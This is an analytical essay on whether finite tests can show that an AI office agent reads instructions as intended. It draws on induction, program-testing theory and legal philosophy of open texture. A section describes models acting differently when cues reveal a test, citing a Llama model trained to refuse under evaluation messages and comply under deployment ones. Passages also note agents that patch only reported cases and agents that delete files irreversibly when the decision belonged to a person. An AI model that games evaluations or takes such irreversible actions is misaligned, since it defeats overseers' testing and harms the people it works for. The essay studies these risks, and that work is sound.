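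Step 5 might still be true for a simpler reason. An agent counts as fully aligned only if it gets every situation right, and hardly any complicated product is free of faults, so an office agent probably misreads *something*. But this is a reason to expect ordinary mistakes, many of which testers can find. It doesn't particularly support the idea of a model that behaves perfectly until it has power over humanity.

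### Gravity, bookkeepers and trained networks

The mere existence of rival hypotheses doesn't make testing useless, because all learning from experience faces the same problem. Every fall anyone has observed is consistent with a law under which gravity stops in 2030, and a bookkeeper's twenty years of honest work are consistent with a plan to stay honest only until the account holds a million pounds.

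The same argument would also weaken Arvan's own proposal. In Scientific American, he recommends treating AI systems as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward aligned behaviour and deter misaligned behaviour. But any evidence that a system responds to deterrence is finite, so it also fits infinitely many functions on which the system later stops responding. Experience can therefore justify some trust in deterrence only if it can also justify some trust in tests.

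A defender of Arvan can reply that simplicity is a safe guide to nature but not to trained systems, because training may leave behind complicated rules that nobody intended. This reply has some merit, since developers adjust an agent until it passes tests much like the ones they will use to judge it, whereas nobody adjusted gravity to pass physicists' experiments. The agent's good results are therefore weaker evidence, because an agent that had merely adapted to that kind of test would get them too. But developers know how they trained the agent and can experiment on the training process, while physicists can't rerun the origin of gravity with different settings. Engineers can also establish facts about a design without testing every case. Intel did this with proofs about its chips after the Pentium division bug, and the Rust programming language does it with automatic checks on the use of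 memory.

It is less clear what "simple" means for a network. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that simplicity is always contingent and that all learning depends on an initial guess, so Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, is not enough to justify learning. Goodman's speaker of "grue" and "bleen" raises the same problem, since what is simple in her language is complicated in ours. A network's design and earlier training, like a language, affect which rules are simple for it. A developer who expects the network to learn the simple rule therefore has to ask which rule is simple for the network, and that may not be the rule she finds simple.

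Learning theory offers a more exact defence of simplicity. An Occam algorithm learns by looking for a hypothesis that fits the data and has a short description. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any bad one will fit many random examples by luck. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues that this does not justify preferring simpler hypotheses, because equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms could prefer the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms that make an Anti-Occam algorithm impossible.

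The standard guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. Suppose an office agent learned from ten thousand drives, none of which had an archive sorted by clients' surnames. It could have a tiny error rate on new drives from the same source, satisfying the guarantee, and still delete every archive sorted by surname.

### How far passed tests can raise the odds

The calculation that updated a tester's odds between two readings uses Bayes' rule, which works for any number of readings. The tester multiplies each reading's probability by the probability that an agent following that reading would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

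Suppose she is considering three readings: the intended one, the literal one, and a hybrid that is literal except in folders called "Legal". She starts by giving them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. As before, an agent spares the archive 95 per cent of the time if its reading protects the archive and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The table shows how her probabilities change if the agent spares every archive, assuming its slips are independent across tests.

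| Reading | Before testing | After one archive in "Legal" | After very many in "Legal" | After one more, sorted by surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60.0% | 83.8% | 85.7% | 99.1% |
| Literal | 30.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Literal except in "Legal" | 10.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 0.9% |

The first archive almost eliminates the plain literal reading. Further archives in "Legal" cannot raise the probability of the intended reading above 85.7 per cent, because the hybrid predicts the same results and the odds stay at 6 to 1 in favour of the intended reading. One archive sorted by surname then does more to distinguish the two than any number of further archives in "Legal".

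More generally, let *h* be the starting probability of the intended reading, and *q* the combined starting probability of all rivals that predict the same behaviour in every test. The tests multiply *h* and *q* by the same factor, so the final probability of the intended reading can never exceed

*h* ÷ (*h* + *q*).

In the example, this is 0.6 ÷ 0.7. A longer suite raises the limit only if it adds discriminating cases that remove rivals from *q*. To exclude misreading with certainty, the tests would have to remove every rival, and premise 3 implies that tests alone can never do that. But premise 3 doesn't imply that *q* is large. In his fifth step, Arvan in effect claims that *q* is always much larger than *h*, and he would need an argument about how training works to support that. Anyone who dismisses the worry because *q* must be tiny would need one too.

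### Is a literal reading harder to exclude than "grue"?

Most people dismiss "grue" because it seems gerrymandered. An agent that follows the manager's wishes only until some arbitrary date seems gerrymandered in the same way, so a preference for simple rules gives it a low starting probability. The same preference may favour literalness, however, because the literal reading of the manager's instruction is in an obvious sense simpler than the intended one. "Delete every file that nobody has opened in a year" is a complete rule, and the intended reading adds exceptions for the archive, the backups and whatever else the firm would miss.

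This is an analysis, not an experimental finding. Suppose that each extra bit in the description of a rule halves its starting probability, and that the exceptions take 20 bits to describe. The literal reading then starts about a million times more probable than the intended one. Each spared archive multiplies the odds in favour of the intended reading by 19, so five varied cases where the two readings differ multiply them by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, which is enough to make the intended reading more likely. A grue-like rule, which changes on a future date, would survive any number of tests before that date. The plain literal reading starts with a greater advantage than such a rule but is far easier to test, because a tester can check it today in any situation where something important went unsaid.

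Hybrids are more troublesome. If a hybrid had to list its exceptions one by one ("Legal", then surnames, then backups), every new kind of test would make it longer, and eventually the intended reading would be shorter. But the rule "Follow the words, except in cases like those that somebody has corrected" is short and passes every test that resembles the corrections from training. This rule is not far-fetched, since some of the agents that Liu and colleagues audited repaired only the instance that the user had reported. Those agents were responding to feedback during a task rather than learning from it in training, so the resemblance is only suggestive. A tester could look for this hybrid by using cases from people who did not help write the training examples.

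Simplicity could also favour the intended reading. Stated in terms of file names and dates, that reading is a long list of exceptions, but in a language with a word for what people want, "do what she wants" is as short as "do what she says". A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well have something like that word, which would fit Barnett's observation that GPT-4 generally did what he meant. Which of these rules is simpler for a given network is an open question.

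### When the agent can recognise a test

In the examples so far, a tester could always improve her suite by adding the situation she had missed. That no longer works if some feature distinguishes the tests from real use. Suppose every file on a simulated drive has the same creation time, to the second, because a script generated them all. An agent might act on the intended reading when the creation times match and on the literal reading when they vary. However many tests the tester adds about surnames, backups and pub quizzes, she will see only good behaviour as long as the same script creates the files.

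In formal terms, let *E* be a way of testing and *D* any record of behaviour that it could produce. Two hypotheses about a system, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under *E* if

*P*(*D* | θ) = *P*(*D* | θ′) for every such *D*.

Passing the suite then shows at most that the system is probably in the same class as one that follows the intended reading everywhere. That class also contains systems that follow the intended reading only when the cue is present. A more varied suite can shrink the class, but no number of tests that all carry the cue can distinguish these systems. The cue can be any feature of the input that differs between testing and use and that can affect the system's behaviour. The system doesn't need to be told that it is being tested, or to have any concept of testing.

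Real models can behave this way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with public parameters, can learn from about 1,500 examples to give the label "refuse" when its system message describes an evaluation and "comply" when the message describes deployment. With the original messages, it gives the right label every time, even for requests that were not in the examples. With reworded messages, it gives the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them, so the learned switch between labels is brittle. Someone deliberately put the switch into the training examples, so this result shows that ordinary training can produce one, but not how often it does so by accident.

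The formal result supports premise 3 and little else. It does not imply that a model that passes its tests is deceiving anyone, or that the tests are useless for finding faults and comparing systems. Nor does it imply that inspecting the model's internals would settle the question, although two systems that behave the same under test might differ internally. Testers can weaken the cue, for instance by replaying copies of real drives instead of generating new ones. The result also assumes that the system is flexible enough to behave differently with and without the cue. If developers know that their system belongs to a more limited class, a finite set of tests may be enough to identify it.

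## When a finite set of tests can prove a program correct

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out conditions under which passing a finite number of tests proves a program correct. In each case, the tester has to know something about the program before testing it. These results bear on premise 4 because they show what developers would need to know about an office agent to be sure that, if it passes every test, it will not misread an instruction later.

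### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) arrived at his dictum by thinking about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The multiplier would perform only a negligible share of these multiplications in its working life. Its users still needed every one to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones their programs would use. A tester could try only a sample, and Dijkstra points out that the sample might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. The manager has a similar problem, since her agent will encounter very few of the possible drives, but she doesn't know which.

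Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. The only hope is to take its internal structure into account. The need is greater for large programs, because if each of *N* components has a probability *p* of being correct, the whole program has a probability of only about *p*ᴺ. With 500 components at 99 per cent each, that is less than 1 per cent. Dijkstra then gave as a corollary the dictum that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none, so in context the dictum is a claim about black boxes.

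A finite set of tests can sometimes prove even a black-box program correct, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some of these cases. A multiplier for 2-bit numbers has only 16 possible input pairs, so a tester can try them all. When there are too many inputs to try, she can sometimes divide them into classes, prove that a program that is correct for one member of a class is correct for every member, and then test one input from each class.

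Trying all 16 pairs also depends on an easily overlooked assumption, that the circuit always gives the same answer to the same pair. A circuit that counted its multiplications and gave wrong answers after the thousandth would pass all 16 tests.

### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is about criteria for choosing tests, such as "include at least one negative number", which many different test sets can satisfy. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets out their two conditions in logical notation. In words, they are:

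- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that the program passes all of them or fails all of them.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, for every input on which the program goes wrong, there is some test set that satisfies the criterion and that the program fails.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program went wrong on any input, then by validity it would fail some test set that satisfies the criterion. By reliability it would then fail the first set too, but it passed that set, so it doesn't go wrong on any input.

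A program that should square whole numbers but doubles them shows why both conditions are necessary. The criterion "use only 0 and 2" is reliable, since the program passes every such test, but it is not valid, since none of them reveals the error. "Use any one number" is valid, because 3 reveals the error, but it is not reliable, because 2 does not. "Use three different numbers" is both reliable and valid, because doubling and squaring agree only at 0 and 2, so at least one of the three numbers will reveal the error.

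The last criterion works only because the program happens to double its input. If a program squared every number correctly except 1,000,003, most sets of three numbers would miss the error, and the criterion would no longer be reliable. So the tester must know what kind of mistake her program might contain before she can judge the criterion.

Weyuker and Ostrand examined this theory in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980) and found a further difficulty. The two conditions are not independent, as Zhu, Hall and May report in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, because every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but passes every permitted test set, which makes the criterion reliable. If the program is correct, it passes every test, so every criterion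 is both reliable and valid, including "use only 0 and 2". To say that a criterion meets both conditions for a particular program is therefore to say that the program will fail the chosen tests if it is wrong at all, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no mechanical procedure can find a reliable test set for every program. Howden calls a test set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one, which combines Goodenough and Gerhart's two conditions. Every program does have a reliable set, because one input on which it fails is enough if the program is wrong, and any set will do if it is right.

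To see why, suppose such a procedure exists. Take any program *Q*, and write a second program that receives a number *n*, runs *Q* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *Q* has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Its specification is "always output 0". The second program meets this specification if and only if *Q* never finishes. The procedure would supply a finite set of tests that settles whether the program meets it, and therefore whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine this for all programs.

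According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then gave up on ideal criteria and looked for practical approximations, such as running every branch of the code at least once. But Howden's result concerns procedures that work for *all* programs, and a tester may know that her program belongs to a narrower class.

### Writing down the hypothesis

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing a program's inputs into groups that are uniform with respect to correctness, meaning that if the program handles one input in a group correctly, it handles all of them correctly. Bougé treats this uniformity as a hypothesis about the program. To draw a conclusion about infinitely many inputs from finitely many results, a tester has to add some general assumption, and testing then becomes a special case of proof. One part of the proof is showing that the tests are adequate, and the other is running them.

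Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, a theory that grew out of joint work with Marie-Claude Gaudel, Bruno Marre and others, makes such assumptions an official part of every test. In this theory, a test set *T* counts for nothing without an oracle *O* and a set of hypotheses *H* about the program. A tester should choose them so that

*H* + success of *T* according to *O* ⇔ correctness.

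The stronger the tester's hypotheses about the program, the fewer tests she needs. She needs none if she assumes the program is correct, but has to try every possible input if she assumes very little. Even a formal proof depends on hypotheses. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have proved correct accept negative numbers and then run forever.

Useful hypotheses lie between the extremes, and Bernot illustrates two kinds with a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. If the new number is larger than the first number in the list, one rule in the specification requires the program to leave the first number in place and insert the new one somewhere in the rest. This rule covers infinitely many lists.

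A *regularity hypothesis* limits the size of the cases. The tester assumes that if the rule holds whenever the rest of the list has at most two numbers, it holds for lists of every length. The longest case then involves four numbers: the new one, the first one and the two that follow. A *uniformity hypothesis* limits the choice of numbers. Bernot counts 24 possible orders of size among the four, and the tester assumes that if the program is right for one choice of numbers in a given order, it is right for every choice in that order. The tester therefore needs only one example of each order.

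Bernot admits that both hypotheses are strong and may seem unreasonable, but defends them on the grounds that testers already rely on such assumptions, usually without stating them, and that testing aims to find counterexamples rather than prove correctness. A programmer who can read the code, however, may have good reason to accept the hypotheses. If she sees that the program goes down the list one number at a time and only compares, she knows that it doesn't treat the number 13 specially and that it handles a list of seven numbers the same way as a list of two. This is what Dijkstra meant by taking the structure into account.

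Without such grounds, a false hypothesis can survive every test that relies on it. Bernot gives the example of a program that manages a stack, a pile of items that users can add to or remove from only at the top. The program keeps a hidden count of how many items a user has added since the last removal, and if the count is exactly one, it misreports the top item. A natural way to check whether two stacks are the same is to compare their heights and then remove the items one by one, reading each. This check never reveals the fault, because it only removes items, and the fault appears only after someone removes an item and then adds one. The tester assumed that a stack has no properties apart from its contents, but this program's stacks also have the hidden count.

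### A turnstile with two states

The best-understood case is the finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states. Its current state and the next input determine its response and its next state. Soucha (2019) uses a turnstile as an example in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*. The turnstile starts in the state Locked. A coin moves it to Unlocked, and further coins leave it there, but coins produce no visible response. If someone pushes the bar, it is stuck when the turnstile is Locked and free when it is Unlocked. Once a person has passed through, the turnstile locks again.

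Now suppose the manufacturer has made a mistake, and a second coin locks the turnstile again. The three tests "push", "coin, coin" and "coin, push" use every transition between states at least once, and the faulty turnstile passes all of them. The second coin puts it into the wrong state, but the test ends before anyone pushes the bar.

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a method for building a test suite that catches every such fault. The tester first writes input sequences that reach every state and use every transition. She then ends each sequence with inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. For the turnstile, one push is enough, because the bar is locked in one state and turns in the other. After she drops tests that repeat the beginning of a longer one, three remain, "push, push", "coin, push, push" and "coin, coin, push".

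If the turnstile has at most two states, these three tests determine its behaviour completely:

1. The bar is stuck at the start but free after one coin, so the coin has moved the turnstile to a different state. There are only two states, so it must be in the other one.
2. The bar is still free after two coins, so the second coin has left the turnstile in that other state.
3. After a coin and a push, the bar is stuck, so the push has returned the turnstile to its first state.
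4. After a push at the start, the bar is still stuck, so that push has changed nothing.

Each of the four transitions could lead to either state and produce any of three responses, so there are 6⁴, or 1,296, possible turnstiles. Only one passes all three tests, which use eight inputs in total. Dijkstra's dictum is therefore false for this machine, because passing them establishes how it will respond to every possible sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

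The argument fails if the machine may have a third state. For example, a turnstile could have two unlocked states and lock again on the third coin in a row. The table compares the three machines.

| Test | Correct turnstile | Locks on second coin | Locks on third coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, push | stuck, stuck | stuck, stuck | stuck, stuck |
| Coin, push, push | –, free, stuck | –, free, stuck | –, free, stuck |
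| Coin, coin, push | –, –, free | –, –, stuck | –, –, free |
| Coin, coin, coin, push | –, –, –, free | –, –, –, free | –, –, –, stuck |

The turnstile with three states passes the first three tests and fails only the fourth. Chow's method can catch this fault too, if the tester knows how many extra states there might be. If the known machine has *n* states and the unknown one has at most *m*, the tester inserts every sequence of up to *m* − *n* inputs before the inputs that identify the state. Each extra state allowed for multiplies the number of the longest tests by the number of different inputs. The turnstile has two inputs, so it needs 3 × 2ᵏ tests for *k* extra states, which is 6 for one extra state and more than three million for twenty. In lecture slides on identifying unknown machines, Yannakakis compares the hard case to a combination lock, which does nothing unusual until someone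 enters the right sequence.

Testing alone cannot determine how many states a machine has. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes Edward Moore's 1956 proof that, for any experiment on a machine, some different machine would have given the same results. Observation can establish a minimum number of states, but not a maximum. Chow's bound therefore has to come from another source, which Chow says is human judgement. In his three applications, he assumed that the correct machine had as many states as the design he was checking.

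The method nevertheless worked on real designs. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences, which revealed a subtle error that testing every transition could have missed. A telephone-switching design with 23 states, 13 inputs and seven additional variables was too large to analyse whole, so Chow split it, analysed only the larger part, and simplified that part to 11 states and five inputs. It still required 135 sequences. His method also covered only the order of operations, not what each operation did to the data.

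### Which hypothesis would an office agent need?

Howden's result does not strictly apply to a language model that accepts prompts of limited length, because testing every prompt would be a reliable strategy. In practice, there are too many prompts to test. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, about two pages of text. Dijkstra's multiplier had fewer than 10¹⁷ possible inputs. If a billion computers had each run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, they would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ tests.

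The state of the world adds further possibilities. The manager's one sentence may apply to a drive with 400 files. Each file either has or hasn't been opened in the past year, and that alone allows about 10¹²⁰ different drives. The right action can also depend on facts the agent hasn't read, such as whether a flood last week destroyed the only other copy of the archive.

These numbers make exhaustive testing impossible, but they don't show that a smaller suite must fail. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs are gibberish, and a few dozen tests may be enough for a list-sorting program even though it has infinitely many inputs. Testing the office agent this way also requires a hypothesis under which a small suite is enough, and each kind of hypothesis described above has a counterpart for the agent.

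The uniformity hypothesis might be "An agent that spares one archive the firm must keep will spare all of them." The agent that spares only folders called "Legal" is a counterexample. The tester has grouped the archives by what they mean to the firm, but the agent may group them differently. The Llama model that learned to switch between "refuse" and "comply" shows how large the difference can be, since rewording the messages usually made it fail. That model was small and its training deliberately narrow, so a large agent may well be more consistent, but a proof requires consistency without exception. Bernot also had a formal specification from which to derive the 24 orders, and there is none here from which to derive the groups.

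A regularity hypothesis would be that an agent that handles every small drive correctly will also handle large ones correctly. But size may cause new problems. A model can't read 40,000 files at once, so it has to work from summaries or samples, which it never has to do with ten files. Large drives also tend to contain kinds of material that small ones lack, such as the records of a company the firm has bought.

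Chow's method requires the tester to know a limit on the number of states. For a model with fixed parameters that reads at most 1,000 tokens and chooses its words without randomness, the limit is around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, since everything it can remember is in those tokens. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. If the agent can also save notes on the drive, the drive's contents count as part of its state. Developers can therefore justify only a limit that is far too large to use. A limit small enough to use, such as "The agent distinguishes only fifty kinds of situation", would be a guess.

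*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) looks more promising. It proves that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs, and that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. The possible settings of a model's parameters form such a set. By Arvan's figure for the size of ChatGPT, the base-2 logarithm is 28 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, that many tests would take almost 900 years, far less than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

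The set of candidate programs has to contain the correct program as well as the actual one. Here, that means some setting of the parameters would have to follow the intended reading in every situation, and nobody knows whether one does. The figure of 28 trillion tests is also an expected number, not a maximum. If each rival differed from the correct program in only one situation, and that situation was different for every rival, the tester would need a separate test for each. Even with 28 trillion tests, someone would have to supply the right answer to every one.

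Any of these hypotheses would be hard to justify for an office agent at present. The list program's code gave grounds for trusting it, but a trained network has no code that states its rules in this way. Researchers who study the internals of networks hope to find a substitute. An agent that behaves well on varied drives is more likely to behave well on similar ones, but this evidence supports only a statistical bound on misreading and cannot rule it out.

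A firm can avoid part of the problem by testing something simpler than the agent. Suppose an ordinary program controls access to the drive and permits a deletion only if the file is not on the retention list, the file is not a backup, and the manager has confirmed the deletion. If the program receives only these three yes-or-no answers and keeps no memory of earlier requests, eight tests prove that it follows its rule. The tests don't show how the agent reads the manager's sentence, and the program can't protect a contract that nobody put on the list.

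Hypotheses about the agent itself can be useful even when nobody can justify them. Bernot's formula implies that if a program passes its tests but is incorrect, at least one hypothesis was false. If the developers write down "An agent that spares one archive will spare all of them" before testing, they can try to refute it with archives sorted by surname, archives in other languages and archives that look like clutter. If the agent passes these tests and later deletes a client's contracts, they will know which assumption to give up.

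## Novel situations and missing right answers

A hypothesis such as "An agent that spares one archive will spare all of them" can fail in a situation that the testers considered but didn't try, or in one they never thought of. Premise 2 covers both cases. How much evidence a passed test suite provides about a new situation depends on how that situation differs from the tested ones.

Often the new case belongs to a familiar kind. The testers tried the agent on fifty drives with contracts filed by year, and the customer's drive is a fifty-first with different contracts and years. Passing the tests is nearly as informative about this drive as about the fifty. The agent could still go wrong on it, but if the agent often went wrong on similar drives, it would probably have failed at least one of the tests.

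A kind of situation can also be rare in the tests and common in use. Suppose the agent deletes one in ten of the archives sorted by clients' surnames, and five of the 1,000 test drives have such an archive. The agent has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of sparing all five, and the developer may then report a perfect score. If a law firm that sorts everything by client buys the agent, only five of the thousand passes are much evidence of how the agent will treat the firm's drive. Once the developer knows how common such archives are in use, she can correct for this by adding more of them to the tests or by giving those results more weight.

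She can't do that for a kind of situation she has no category for. Some security teams place decoy files on a drive, with names like "old passwords", and set an alarm that goes off when anyone opens one. Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so if someone does, it suggests an intruder. After a quiet year, the decoys are unopened and their contents are worthless, but an agent that deletes them disables the alarm. If the testers sorted files into clutter, records and backups, they would have had no prompt to consider a file that is useful because employees have no reason to open it. Passing the tests is then evidence about how the agent will treat decoys only if the agent has some general habit, such as finding out why a file exists before deleting it, and the tests exercised that habit.

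A test suite that includes copies of real drives might contain decoys by chance. But a tester who mistook the decoys for clutter would score deleting them as a pass, so the suite would miss the failure even though it included the situation that causes it.

### The oracle problem

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker challenged the assumption that a tester can always tell whether an output is correct. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output would take an extraordinary amount of time. She described three kinds of program with this problem, and the office agent resembles all of them:

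- Some programs exist to find an answer that nobody knows. The manager delegates the clean-up partly because she doesn't know what is on the drive.
- Some produce more output than anyone can check, such as a list of 40,000 deletions.
- With others, the tester has a mistaken idea of what the program should do, as with the decoys.

Weyuker also suggested ways to manage without a full oracle. Testers can use simple inputs whose answers they know, or reject plainly wrong results even when they don't know the right answer. They can also have someone independently write a second program for the same job, a "pseudo-oracle", and compare the outputs. For the office agent, two separately trained agents could clean copies of the same drive, and a person would look only at the files they disagreed on. This would save a lot of work, but two agents that learned from much the same text might both mistake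 the decoys for clutter, and then nobody would look at them.

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes an oracle as a useful tool that sometimes misses an error or raises a false alarm. An oracle that passes an agent that deleted the decoys misses an error. A rule that the agent must spare every folder called "Legal" raises a false alarm when the folder holds old pub quiz questions.

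In these examples there is a right answer, and the oracle gets it wrong. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that in some new situations nobody has settled the right answer. Philosophers of language and law have argued about that possibility since the 1940s.

### Giant cats and toy cars

In his paper "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life. He asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. The way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle the question. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts that Waismann called this phenomenon *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and that the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture". Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness.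 People often meet doubtful cases of a vague word like "heap", but they rarely meet a doubtful case of "cat", even though one could always appear. As Margalit summarizes the idea in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how a term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all.

The manager's sentence also has open texture. If an AI search tool reads the text of a contract to answer an employee's question, it is unclear whether anybody has opened the contract. Few office workers had a reason to ask this before such tools existed.

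A critical study, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A tester who merely doesn't know whether the search tool "opened" the contract can investigate further, but investigating won't give her an answer if the word has no settled meaning for this case.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. He says the rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate, but also has a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In those cases, a judge can't determine by logic how to classify the object, and someone has to take responsibility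 for deciding.

Hart later gave two reasons why no lawmaker can avoid this, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. People don't know all the combinations of circumstances the future may bring, so their aims are partly undecided. Whoever banned vehicles had chosen quiet over drivers' convenience, but had not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because they hadn't thought of such cars. When the first one arrives, they have to weigh the two interests, which makes their original aim more definite. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's idea to fit Waismann's argument about verification. For an instruction, it helps to distinguish the two ideas. The search tool raises a question about the word "opened", whereas the acquired competitor's files raise a question about what the manager wants, which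 she would still face if every word in her sentence were precise.

Hart's two handicaps correspond to premises 2 and 5. He also describes a tempting response to them, which is to pick some features of the plain case and apply them everywhere, whatever the consequences. A tester could do the same by ruling that "opened" means "has a date in the access log". This would give her a criterion for every drive, including ones she had never imagined. But the criterion would be the literal reading, so she would fail an agent for sparing the archive.

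### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied that Hart had misunderstood even the easy cases. Schauer (2008) notes that Hart's remarks on clear cases were almost offhand, and that Fuller took him to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck fits the dictionary definition of a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller argues that an ordinary car is an easy case because people can see what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot.

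Fuller's other example involves two men and a law against sleeping in railway stations. The first is a passenger who has dozed off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The second has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law punishes the passenger and lets the other man go. Fuller asks whether a judge who does the reverse has been unfaithful to the law, and clearly thinks not.

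Fuller's account suggests that a tester can find cases to score with confidence by listing the purposes the manager might plausibly have and checking whether they all lead to the same action. Deleting an old draft of a party invitation makes sense whether the manager wants to cut storage costs or make documents easier to find. Ten thousand photographs from past office parties take up a lot of space, but they sit in their own folder and don't make documents harder to find, so whether to delete them depends on the manager's purpose.

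### Can an agent misread what nobody settled?

The competitor's disputed customer files are a harder case because the manager never considered them. If the agent deletes them, whether it has misread her instruction depends on what, if anything, makes an answer right in such a case.

The right answer might be what the manager would say if someone put the case to her with all the facts, but this works only if her answer is stable. The test is close to the one that made the rule against double charging part of what the shop owner intended, and a tester can apply it by asking the manager. But she may want to keep the files if the firm's lawyer briefs her first, and want them gone if the finance director does, even though both give her the same facts. In that case, there is no single answer she would give. A tester who asks her gets a decision and may mistake it for a report of what she meant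 all along.

Fuller looks for the purpose of the instruction. This doesn't require interviewing its author, and it often gives an answer even when the author never considered the case. The purpose of clearing out a drive rules out deleting the decoys, because people don't tidy up to disable an alarm. But Hart's toy car is a problem for this approach, because a purpose can itself be undecided. The manager wanted less clutter without serious harm to the firm. That doesn't settle whether losing another company's customer records is a serious harm when nobody yet knows whether the firm may use them.

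Hart's own view implies that such a case has no right answer until someone decides it. If so, the agent that deleted the customer files didn't misread the instruction, because the instruction had no intended reading for that case. The agent was still wrong to make a decision that belonged to the manager, and to make it in a way she couldn't reverse.

These answers are more compatible than they seem. Purpose settles most new cases, and what the author would have decided settles some of the others, as long as that wouldn't depend on who explained the case to her. Where neither settles the case, it is hard to see what else could make an answer right before someone chooses one. So Premise 5 is true, but of fewer cases than disagreement alone would suggest.

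A tester can also write a criterion for some unsettled cases without settling them, for example by requiring the agent to leave the customer files alone and tell the manager about them. But she must first recognise that the case is unsettled, and the criterion works less well when waiting could also do harm, as when the firm's storage contract ends tonight and the provider will then erase whatever is left. An agent that asks about everything would also pass such tests. Two of the models behaved roughly this way when Bila and colleagues had them build block structures.

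Suppose the manager decides in June that the firm will keep the customer files. From then on, deleting similar files would be a misreading. A test suite that the developers ran in March could not have checked the agent against that decision, however many situations it contained.

### What happens when written principles conflict

A *model spec* is a document in which a developer instructs its language models on how to behave in as many situations as it can foresee. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests to which such documents give no clear answer.

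Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a user's request that forced an answer to trade one value off against the other. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. In one request, somebody with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

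Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score the models' answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

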